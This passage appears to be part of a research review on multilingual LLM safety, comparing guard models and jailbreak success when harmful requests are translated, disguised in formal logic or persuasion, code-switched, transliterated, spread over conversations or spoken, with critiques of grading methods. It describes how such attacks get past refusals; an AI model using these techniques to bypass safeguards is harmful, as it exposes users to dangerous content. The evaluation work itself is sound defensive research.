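Language coverage has grown quickly. Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model, is described as covering 119 languages, and its AUPRC on the general Southeast Asian prompts fell only from 94.1 in English to 90.6 in the local languages. PolyGuard's Qwen version fell from 92.2 to 85.2. For answers about local norms, Qwen3Guard did as well in the local languages as in English (72.9 and 72.6). Newer models don't always have smaller drops, though. Llama Guard 4 lost 8.0 points on the general prompts, while the older Llama Guard 3 lost 3.5.

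*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* uses a harder test, in which harmful and harmless messages can share the same alarming word. For example, a slur might be an attack in one message and a term that a community has reclaimed in another. The researchers compared five open systems with individual native speakers in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

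More capable filters did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened. The test cases are deliberately difficult, so these results don't measure how often a filter fails on ordinary messages. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, so an independent replication would be useful.

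Another approach is meant to work regardless of language. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built MLJailDe, a jailbreak detector that runs separately from the chat model it protects. They translated English prompts into other languages and back, filtered out bad translations using scores for accuracy and meaning, and checked that the translated jailbreaks still worked. The resulting dataset has 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts in 11 languages.

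The detector turns each prompt into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Training moves jailbreaks with the same intent closer together, whatever their language, and away from harmless prompts. If this works, a Korean jailbreak ends up near its English equivalent, and the detector can treat them alike.

Jiang and colleagues report an F1 of 98.5%, and an average of 97.1% for languages absent from the training data. These scores are excellent, but the dataset is small and every prompt in it started in English. The 97.1% measures performance on new languages, not necessarily on new jailbreaks, so before relying on it, a buyer should ask whether translations of the same English prompt appeared in both the training and test data. Attacks first written in Hausa or Thai would be a better test.

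### How many answers should people grade?

A reasonable minimum, based on ordinary sampling arithmetic, is to grade 300 answers per language: 200 that the judge passed and 100 that it flagged, or all the flagged answers if there are fewer than 100. Most of the sample comes from the passed answers because they contain any harm the judge missed and are the large majority in most tests. If the judge flags more than about a third of all answers, grading 200 of each is safer.

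The evaluator should choose the answers at random within each group, mix them together and hide the judge's verdict. Two native speakers should grade each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. At a minute per answer, this takes the first two people five hours each. The evaluator can then estimate the real rate of harmful answers:

harmful rate = (share flagged × share of flagged answers that are harmful) + (share passed × share of passed answers that are harmful)

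In the Japanese test of the first model, the judge flagged 10.25% of answers, all correctly, but 11.1% of the answers it passed were also unacceptable. The estimated share of unacceptable answers is therefore 10.25% + (89.75% × 11.1%), or roughly 20%, about twice what the judge flagged. In a large test with the same rates, grading 200 passed answers would give this estimate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Grading 50 would give a margin of about 8 points, so the real share could be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

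With a margin of error of 4 points in each language, a difference between two languages smaller than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Even if people find nothing harmful in a sample of 50 answers that the judge passed, it could be missing harm in up to 6% of all the answers it passes. With a sample of 200, the limit is about 1.5%.

An evaluator who can't complete 300 checks in a language can still publish the judge's scores, but should label them as unvalidated and avoid ranking that language against others. Evaluators should count answers in the wrong language separately, because grading English replies to Telugu prompts doesn't show that a judge can read Telugu. They should also repeat the checks whenever the judge, its instructions or the tested model changes.

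## Are models less safe when the same request is translated?

The simplest test sends a model one harmful request in a single message, once in English and once in another language. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used this test with prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts in English, but to nearly half of them in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The rate was below 15% in each high- or medium-resource language tested.

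The study is better known for a higher figure, 79%, a combined rate that counts a prompt as successful if it worked in at least one of several low-resource languages. Like the combined MultiJail figure for ChatGPT, it applies to an attacker who keeps trying different languages, not to someone who asks once in Zulu. The 79% is often repeated without this qualification, as in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers.

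Among low-resource languages, jailbreaks succeeded less often in Hmong and Guarani because GPT-4 gave more unclear answers in them. As a group, low-resource languages had higher jailbreak success rates than the others on every topic except child sexual abuse material, where medium-resource languages matched them because many of those prompts worked in Thai.

Deng and colleagues reported in the same year that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones. The pattern is the same, but the rates were much lower, with ChatGPT averaging about 10% across nine languages. Their low-resource languages included Swahili, which has far more text than Zulu, and the prompts and model also differed.

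Both results are three years old and come from models that developers have since replaced. Marx and Dunaiski retested the attack with African languages in 2026, and several other teams have tested newer models.

### Some open models now have almost no gap

The best recent evidence on open models comes from Neuwinger and colleagues. They translated 200 English prompts from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, into 60 languages, and 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, into 44. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

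| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
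| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Translation barely changed how safe Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS were. Olmo and the two older Apertus models were less safe after translation in nearly every language on both sets. Llama was less safe in English on both sets, and 22 of the 61 configurations in the MultiJail analysis described earlier were also less safe in English. A developer who tested only in English on HarmBench would have rated Olmo as safe as GPT-OSS and much safer than Llama, although Llama gave fewer harmful answers than Olmo to the translated prompts.

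Models that give fewer harmful answers can also refuse more harmless prompts. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the translated HarmBench prompts, down from 10.1% for the older 8B model, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more prompts in general. Qwen3.5's HarmBench results are more encouraging because it refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts, though it refused 17.0% on WildGuard.

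Part of each difference between English and the other languages could come from how the prompts were rewritten. To get around refusals by the translating model, the team removed the harmful words from each prompt, translated what remained and then inserted new harmful terms. They also paraphrased some prompts. The English columns use the original prompts. Llama's fall from 13.0% to 5.3%, for instance, could mean that it handles other languages more safely or that the rewritten requests were easier to refuse. The pipeline also produces English prompts that go through every step except translation, and those would be a fairer baseline.

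### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports much larger effects. The study covers ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measures the conditional bypass rate, which is the share of a model's safe answers that are lost when the request is translated. The mean rate ranged from 21.9% for the most resistant model to 44.4% for the least resistant.

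Migone has a commercial connection to the subject. In January 2026 Welo Data (2026) announced that Migone would present its research on this topic at a technology conference in Qatar. The company belongs to the translation firm Welocalize and describes itself as "the leader in high-quality multilingual AI training data" (Welo Data, 2025). Welo Data would benefit if developers concluded that they needed more such data. That isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong, but replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be valuable.

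Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) almost certainly describes the same project, with ten models, the same number of languages and a report with nearly the same title. If so, the data existed by November 2025, and the models are older than the paper's October 2026 date suggests.

According to the company's article, the prompts came from five existing datasets, including AdvBench, MultiJail and HarmBench, and covered 14 categories of harm. Commercial systems translated them into the other languages, with human review and spot checks, and an automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 answers. That works out at roughly 266 prompts per language for each model, or about 19 per category, so a result for one category in one language would be very rough.

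Some of the prompts were "controversial" or safe rather than harmful. One of the five datasets, PHTest, tests for over-refusal. If controversial prompts count towards the bypass rate, reasonable people may find some of the "unsafe" answers acceptable. Welo Data reports high agreement between the grader and human experts, but gives no figure and no breakdown by language.

### Bad translation and language families

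According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Niger-Congo includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. If 20% of answers in those Indo-European languages were unsafe, odds 60–90% higher would mean about 29–32% in the other two families. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference.

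The company suggests that models do worse in these language families because they were trained on less text in them. Migone is more cautious. Bypasses were concentrated in some families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models, but every model received the same translated prompts, so any flaws in the translations were shared too. Translation systems also tend to be weakest in languages with little text. Some translations may have degenerated into repetition or nonsense, and a garbled request can lose the words that would have triggered a refusal. The differences between families could therefore reflect translation quality as well as the models' behavior.

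Poor translation is a less convincing explanation for why the models differed. The pattern across languages varied significantly from one model to another, and this variation remained under every control that Migone applied. All ten models received the same text, so the variation must depend partly on the models, even if only on how they react to badly translated text.

### Why the ranking of models kept changing

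Migone estimated the bypass rate in three ways from the same set of answers. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, so the study doesn't give buyers a reliable basis for choosing between models.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Two models each receive 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts answered safely in English | 50 | 50 |
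| Of these, unsafe after translation | 5 | 7 |
| Hard prompts answered safely in English | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 20 | 6 |
| Bypass rate on the model's own safe prompts | 25 ÷ 90 = 28% | 13 ÷ 60 = 22% |
| Bypass rate on the 60 prompts both answered safely | 10 ÷ 60 = 17% | 13 ÷ 60 = 22% |

Model A looks worse when each model is scored on the prompts it answered safely in English, because A's set includes more hard prompts, which are the most likely to get unsafe answers after translation. A looks better when the models are scored only on the prompts both answered safely in English, assuming A answers half of the ten shared hard prompts unsafely after translation, as it does with hard prompts generally. The usual conditional rate can therefore penalise a model for being safer in English.

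The conditional bypass rate also doesn't measure how much harmful answers increased. Welo Data sorts the ten models into four groups by how much their overall unsafe rate rose after translation. The rise was 20–25 percentage points in the most affected group, but under 6 points in a group that was unsafe in every language. If the two accounts describe the same data, at least one model had a conditional bypass rate of 21.9% or more even though its overall unsafe rate rose by less than 6 points.

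Those figures are compatible because the conditional rate excludes prompts that a model answered unsafely in English, and some of those answers can become safe after translation. The main problem with such a model is that it is already unsafe in English.

### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* is often relevant to buyers in India because its prompts concern caste, religion, local politics and health myths. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Ten models answered every translated prompt, and GPT-4o labeled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

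The label was the same in all languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Even fairly consistent answers could produce a figure this low, because all 12 have to match. If each answer had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The paper also gives each model a consistency score, from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. These scores must measure something less strict, perhaps how often an answer gets the most common label.

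A change of label doesn't always mean a change in safety. An answer that moves from "safe" to "refusal" counts as a disagreement, although both are fine for a harmful prompt. The instructions for human graders also allow a clear refusal to be labelled "safe", so identical behaviour could receive different labels.

The models also had a limit of 200 tokens per answer. Tokenisers, which split text into word pieces, often need more pieces for Odia or Kannada than for Hindi, so answers in those languages would tend to break off earlier. Under the guidelines, graders label incomplete answers as ambiguous. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had especially high rates of ambiguous answers. The paper attributes this to weak training in those languages, but truncation could be part of the reason.

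The differences between models are much clearer:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 49.5% | 16.0% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5, the two small models in the test, produced just over half of all the unsafe answers. Mistral also refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. These percentages aren't attack success rates, because they include harmless prompts, which make up a quarter of the set.

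IndicSafe shows that a model's behaviour can vary between Hindi and Odia, but its main results give no overall unsafe rate in English, so they can't show how much less safe a model becomes when requests are translated from English. One example may even show a model answering less safely in English than in some Indian languages. A question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes is labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi, but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. If the labels grade the answers, as they are supposed to, the clearly unsafe answers were those in English and Hindi, yet the paper presents the example as a way to bypass safeguards by switching languages.

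### A small test with a clear difference

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* directly compares translated requests with English ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) to translated requests and none out of 75 in English. If the model were equally safe in every language, the chance of a result this lopsided would be 0.13%, according to the note.

That calculation treats all the translated prompts as unrelated, although each English prompt appears five times. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. Tagalog had the fewest unsafe answers of the translated languages, but five prompts got a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Tagalog, and none got the reverse. If the two languages were equally safe, all five unsafe answers would be in Tagalog about 3% of the time, the same chance as five coin tosses all coming up heads.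 For Swahili and Bengali, with eight such prompts each, the chance is 0.4%. The difference is therefore probably real for these prompts and this grader.

Most of the unsafe answers came from HarmBench's "contextual" prompts, which include background text along with the request. The model answered 24 of 125 translated contextual prompts unsafely (19%). For standard prompts, which contain only the request, it was 11 of 250 (4%). If the model were equally unsafe in English on standard prompts, the note's method would give a 13% chance of seeing no unsafe English answers, so these prompts alone are weak evidence that translation makes the model less safe.

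A small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, graded all the answers. No Yoruba speaker checked the six contextual answers behind the 24% rate in Yoruba. The note fairly describes the experiment as an existence proof, but it also calls its numbers a lower bound because machine translation misses slang and local references. The numbers could equally be too high if the guard model mislabelled harmless Yoruba answers.

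The note left out HarmBench's copyright prompts because a lower failure rate in Yoruba would have reflected the model's lack of ability. It would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 covered harmful requests in English only. The company's 2026 cards cover seven languages and report small differences between them.

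This is progress, and it doesn't contradict Migone's results, because a test in seven languages leaves out at least 72 of the 79 languages in that study. A developer can test the product as customers use it, with all its safeguards running. But the developer also chooses the prompts, the languages and the grader, so a small difference reported in its own card is weaker evidence than the same result from an outside team.

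The industry accepts that safety training and testing cover few languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for serious cyberattacks. The brief acknowledges that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, involves only a few high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief also cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, as recognition of the gap.

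Averages across languages are a poor guide to weapons risks, because someone seeking help with a weapon can try every language and needs only one to work. But an answer has to be accurate to be dangerous. A model that writes poor Hmong might comply with a harmful request but give useless instructions, so testers need to check the content as well as whether the model refused.

### Why the results disagree

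Whether a model is less safe in translation can depend on the prompts used to test it. Gemma 4 gave harmful answers more often in English than in translation on HarmBench (6.5% vs. 4.2%), but less often in English on WildGuard (0.8% vs. 3.2%). The same team ran both tests with the same grader and translation method.

Results also depend on the type of harm tested. GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied with Neuwinger and colleagues' translated requests, but Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which the same model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test that only counts compliance with harmful requests would miss this failure of knowledge. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, which used 400 prompts in each of three languages, cultural stereotypes were the harm most likely to get past safeguards in Nigerian Pidgin,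 and a benchmark limited to bombs and malware would miss them too.

The size of the safety gap between English and other languages can depend on which languages a study tests, and languages with less text online do not always show a larger gap. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has more text online than Bengali. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 11 languages they tested.

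A deployed filter can hide how the model itself would respond. The Llama-3.1-8B test in the translational note ran on a laptop with no separate filter. IndicSafe tested its models as black boxes through online interfaces, so a refusal might have come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference doesn't matter to a user, but a company that downloads an open model and runs it without the filter may get a much less safe product than the one tested.

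How much models have improved since 2023 is hard to tell. The translational note compares its 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the drop. However, Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, less than a year after the GPT-4 study. The two figures were also calculated differently. The 79% counts prompts on which the model failed in at least one of several languages, while the 9.3% is an average across languages. Based on the note's published totals, the 2023 method would give between 8 and 35 of the 75 prompts, or 11% to 47%. This is still well below 79%, but the models and prompts differ, so the improvement could be smaller or larger than it looks.

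Grading may be the least visible cause of disagreement. Three teams have tested Llama-3.1-8B, so neither the model's age nor its training can explain their different results:

| Test | Failures in English | Failures in other languages | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translational note | 0% | 6.7–10.7% | A small guard model called the answer unsafe |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | 2.5% | 19.4% in Bengali, 30.5% in Turkish | The model didn't refuse |
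| M-ALERT | 2.8% | 0.6–1.2% | A larger guard model called the answer unsafe |

The first two tests both include Bengali, with failure rates of 10.7% and 19.4%. The stricter definition probably accounts for some of that difference, since a model can fail to refuse without producing anything harmful. M-ALERT also used different prompts and languages. Running all three sets of prompts in the same languages and grading every answer by both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grading.

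## Which conditions make the gap wider or narrower?

The tests in the previous section mostly send a model one plain request. Attackers often disguise a request or spread it over a conversation, and ordinary users mix languages, ask about local matters and speak instead of typing. Any of these can raise the attack success rate in every language, so we need to compare the gap, which is the rate in another language minus the rate in English. Suppose an attack raises the rate from 5% to 80% in English and from 10% to 70% in Swahili. The model is now far less safe in both languages, but the gap has gone from 5 percentage points to minus 10.

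### Longer conversations

Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English and four African languages. They used 47 single-turn requests from MultiJail and 55 multi-turn conversations from a collection of successful English jailbreaks. They translated these into the African languages with Google Translate and kept only the translations that scored well above average on three quality measures.

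Single requests rarely produced harmful responses. DeepSeek was the only model with a rate above 10%, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the overall difference between languages wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089), and the 17.4% rate represents only about eight prompts.

Marx and Dunaiski describe this as a large fall since 2023, when ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was supposedly 83.49%. They probably compared two different attacks. Deng and colleagues' average for plain requests was 10.19% across nine languages, so a Swahili rate of 83.49% would leave an average of only 1% for the other eight. The 83.49% figure fits their role-play jailbreak much better.

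Multi-turn conversations worked far more often, in English as well as the other languages:

| Language | Scripted conversations | Conversations led by people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

In the scripted test, English had the highest rate, but this doesn't show that models are safer in isiXhosa. The conversations had been selected because they had already worked in English, which favored English in the test. Models also gave more unrelated or garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

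The paper attributes the low rates in those two languages to poor translation, because the rates rose by 12 to 13 points when native speakers corrected the opening message and then led the conversation themselves. (The paper's conclusion gives larger gains, which don't match its results table.) I don't think this comparison supports that explanation, because the English rate rose by 15 points with no translation to correct. People could also adapt to the model's replies, which a script can't do, and they tested only three models, leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven. Skill mattered a lot too, with success rates in isiZulu ranging from 29% for one translator to 79% for another.

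### Adversarial wording

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent plain and disguised versions of the same requests to six models in ten languages. One type of attack restates the request in formal logic. The other surrounds it with text that its designers tuned against GPT-4o to discourage refusal.

The researchers report that high-resource languages were safer under plain requests but relatively more vulnerable to both attacks. They base this on how the languages rank. Averaging their HarmBench results over the six models gives a more mixed picture:

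| Unsafe answers | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Formal logic | 52% | 51% | 37% |
| Text that discourages refusal | 62% | 66% | 64% |

Only the logic attack reversed the gap. The other attack nearly closed it on HarmBench, but on AdvBench low-resource languages were still less safe, at 70% compared with 63%.

Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand disguised requests better in languages they know well. This could reverse the gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model understands all undisguised harmful requests in English and 90% of them in Telugu. It complies with 8% of the requests it understands in English and 30% in Telugu, so the attack success rates are 8% and 27%. When the attacker disguises the requests, the model understands 95% of them in English but only 40% in Telugu, and it complies with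 60% and 75% of those. The attack success rates become 57% and 30%. Telugu now looks safer, although the model is still more likely to comply with a request it understands in Telugu than with one it understands in English.

These numbers are close to the real averages, which were 7% and 32% for plain requests and 58% and 29% for logic. That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. The published rates count only unsafe answers and set incoherent ones aside. If comprehension is the cause, incoherent or off-topic answers should become much more common when the attacker switches from plain to disguised Telugu.

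The averages also hide a split between models. Under the attack that discourages refusal, the two Qwen models and the smaller Llama gave unsafe answers about 98% of the time in English and 75% in the low-resource languages. They had almost no English safety left to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English but 47.5% in Swahili, and GPT-4o went from 15% in English to 82% in Bengali. For these two models the attack opened a gap that plain requests had barely shown. Claude usually recognised the trick in English, but in Turkish it complied with a request that it had refused in English. (Native speakers checked a sample of the automatic grades in every language except Swahili.)

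*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to disguise 300 harmful questions by rewriting them in six persuasive styles, such as an appeal to authority, then translated them into four Indian languages with Google Translate. The average attack success rate across five open models was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi.

Hindi has the highest average rate of harmful answers among the four Indian languages because of one model, Llama-3-Nanda, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English. It gave harmful answers to 68.3% of the Hindi prompts but only 23.2% of the Punjabi ones. Without this model, Bengali has the highest average, at 76.3%, and Hindi falls to third.

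Persuasion raised compliance by about 32 points for Gemma 3 4B and 39 for Qwen3-8B, compared with plain requests in the same Indian languages. It raised compliance by only 11 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which already complied with many of the plain requests.

Mondal and colleagues also found direct evidence that a model can appear safer in a language because it writes that language poorly. When they required answers in English, the jailbreak success rate for Punjabi prompts about illegal activity rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The prompts hadn't changed, so the model had evidently understood many of them before but answered too poorly to be counted as harmful. The judge model may also grade English answers more harshly. In a separate check of 400 answers, it rated 73% as harmful, compared with 67% for human raters.

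### Mixed languages and scripts

*Minionese* compares four ways of altering the same 385 AdvBench prompts: ordinary translation, code-switching, transliteration (writing a language in another script) and repeated machine translation. It tests three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. It counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which makes the rates very high. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate for ordinary Yoruba translations was 100%, far above any rate of unsafe answers in the translational note's test of the same model.

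*TukaBench*, which counts off-topic answers separately, shows how far refusals and harm can diverge. The table compares English with the average for seven African languages.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African | Harmful, English | Harmful, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
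| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 17.9% | 11.6% |

GPT-3.5 refused far less often in African languages but gave no more harmful answers, because 44.1% of its answers did not address the request. Its attack success rate would have risen from 44% to 82% by the measure used in *Minionese*. Claude Haiku 4.5 did have a real gap, giving more than twice as many harmful answers in African languages.

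Even with that caution, the *Minionese* results suggest that the kind of alteration matters. For code-switching, the team translated a short part of each prompt and left the rest in English. The rates varied less between resource tiers than with full translation. In Yoruba, they were 82% for Llama and 62% for Aya. However, a model that can't interpret the translated words might process the prompt as a harmless English question and answer that. The code-switched prompts in *TukaBench* should be a more realistic test, because native speakers corrected them to sound natural.

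Writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script had the largest effect. Llama failed to refuse 99% of Korean and Hindi prompts written this way. Many Hindi speakers type like this every day. Safety filters also did badly on such text in the moderation study described earlier.

The results for languages that already use the Latin alphabet look wrong. Converting Scottish Gaelic to Latin letters should change almost nothing, but Qwen's rate fell from 90% with ordinary translation to 0% after conversion. The paper attributes the pattern to script, but I suspect an error in the conversion or the grading, at least for these languages.

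The team translated each prompt into the target language, back into English and then into the target language again. This raised the rate from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya, and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama. The language and the intended request stayed the same, so people who build benchmarks with rough machine translation could measure a large "language gap" that comes partly from their translation software.

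### Is it the language or the place?

A harmful request in Korean about a Korean bank differs from one in English about an American bank in both language and setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using four versions of each of 670 requests, combining English or Korean with American or Korean people and institutions. Another 565 requests have no local references and vary only in language. The requests concern weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, and most are disguised in some way.

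The researchers graded answers from 14 models on a scale from 0 to 100. Each request has its own checklist of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details, and the most dangerous details count three times as much as the least dangerous.

On average, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by 4. The language effect appeared in 12 of the 14 models. Part of it was general caution, since models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. But when models did answer a harmful request, most gave less harmful content in Korean.

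Lee and colleagues then removed the disguises and sent short, direct requests. The average language effect fell to 0.9 points, but only because it ran in opposite directions in different groups of models. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points. The five general-purpose open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points, although they had complied less often in Korean when the requests were disguised.

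This resembles the reversal under the logic attack, but poor comprehension is a less likely cause here because Korean has plenty of text online. Experts had refined the disguised prompts by testing them repeatedly on American models. The prompts' effectiveness may have depended partly on their exact English wording, which would explain why translation weakened the attack. The fairest comparison would have attackers put equal effort into each language.

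Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, come closer to that. They built 450 attacks for each of ten countries in the local language, starting from harms such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of rent. Models generated the attacks and two native speakers per country chose the underlying requests. Korean prompts now succeeded *more* often than American ones:

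| Model | US | South Korea | Türkiye | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 69.3% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 30.9% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 80.0% |

This supports the idea that translation weakens attacks, but the requests also differ between countries, so the UAE's high rates could reflect the Arabic language, the local harms or better attacks. As in GSMA's contest, the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on a model. It also counts partial guidance as a success, and both choices raise the percentages.

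For Africa, *TukaBench* compares faithful translations of 100 English prompts with versions in the same language adapted to African places and institutions. Models refused the adapted prompts least often, which is the opposite of the place effect in Korea. But the adapted prompts often contain extra names and details, so they aren't exact counterparts. Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean more harm. Only the Korean study changes the setting while keeping the rest of the request nearly fixed, and it covers one pair of countries.

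Knowing a country's customs is a different skill from resisting attacks. Choi and colleagues tested knowledge of customs with ordinary requests that contain a hidden problem, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where many people consider this disrespectful. A model passes if it notices the problem, and models that resisted jailbreaks well didn't always do well on this test. Among the 27 local models they tested, those with low attack success rates also tended to give many irrelevant or incoherent answers (a correlation of −0.81).

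### Speech

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, reviewed 38 speech models and found that only three had any documented safety evaluation beyond English. They then built RedVox, a benchmark in which volunteers read harmful or stereotyped statements aloud in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Nobody optimised these statements to get past a safeguard, so they aren't adversarial jailbreaks.

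Across eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral, an open model, had the largest gap, with 28% of its answers unsafe in French and Spanish and about 13% in English. The prompts weren't fully matched, since each of the other languages used only half of the English material. Even so, seven of the eight models were less safe in every other language than in English, and the eighth was less safe in all of them except Spanish.

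Adding audio also made most of the open models less safe. The researchers sent the same written request alone and with six seconds of silence or background noise. Although the audio added no information, it raised these models' share of unsafe or borderline answers, by up to 20 points for Voxtral. Spoken content raised the share further, but that comparison is less exact because the spoken version splits the request between a recording and a written question.

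Speech therefore raises the overall risk, but these averages don't show that it widens the gap between languages. RedVox also covers only languages with a lot of training data, so the doubling outside English may understate the problem for Swahili or Bengali speakers. Savoldi and colleagues had trouble collecting even this much data because only half of the 52 volunteers agreed to release their recordings. Many worried that someone could identify their voice and connect it with the harmful words.

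All the studies in this section grade what a model writes or says. None tests an agent that can send messages or run code, and that could take a harmful action if it misunderstood an instruction in Swahili.

### Strength of the evidence

In this table, "reverses" means that English became the less safe language.

| Condition | Effect on the gap | Strength of evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
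| Multi-turn conversation | Reverses, while rates rise in every language | Good for the rise, weak for the reversal | Seven commercial models from 2024–25 |
| Formal logic | Reverses | Moderate; two prompt sets agree | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, four open models |
| Text that discourages refusal | Widens for the two closed models, reverses for the weakest open ones | Moderate; the attack was tuned on one model | The same six |
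| Persuasion | Little consistent gap | Weak; machine-translated prompts | Five open models |
| Code-switching | Smaller differences between resource tiers than with full translation | Weak; counts every non-refusal | Three small open models |
| Latin letters for Korean or Hindi | Widens | Weak; same scoring problem | The same three |
| Repeated machine translation | Widens for Korean and Hindi | Weak; same scoring problem | The same three |
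| Korean, disguised requests | Reverses | Good, but for one language | 14 open and closed models |
| Korean, direct requests | Widens for general open models, reverses for closed ones | Moderate | The same 14 |
| Local setting | Less harm in the Korean study, fewer refusals in the African one | Conflicting | 14 models in the Korean study, 13 or more in the African one |
| Speech | Unclear, while overall risk rises | Moderate for the rise; five European languages | Eight speech models |

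## Why does safety learned in English carry over only in part?

When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, the cause could be any of three problems inside the model, or a faulty test. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
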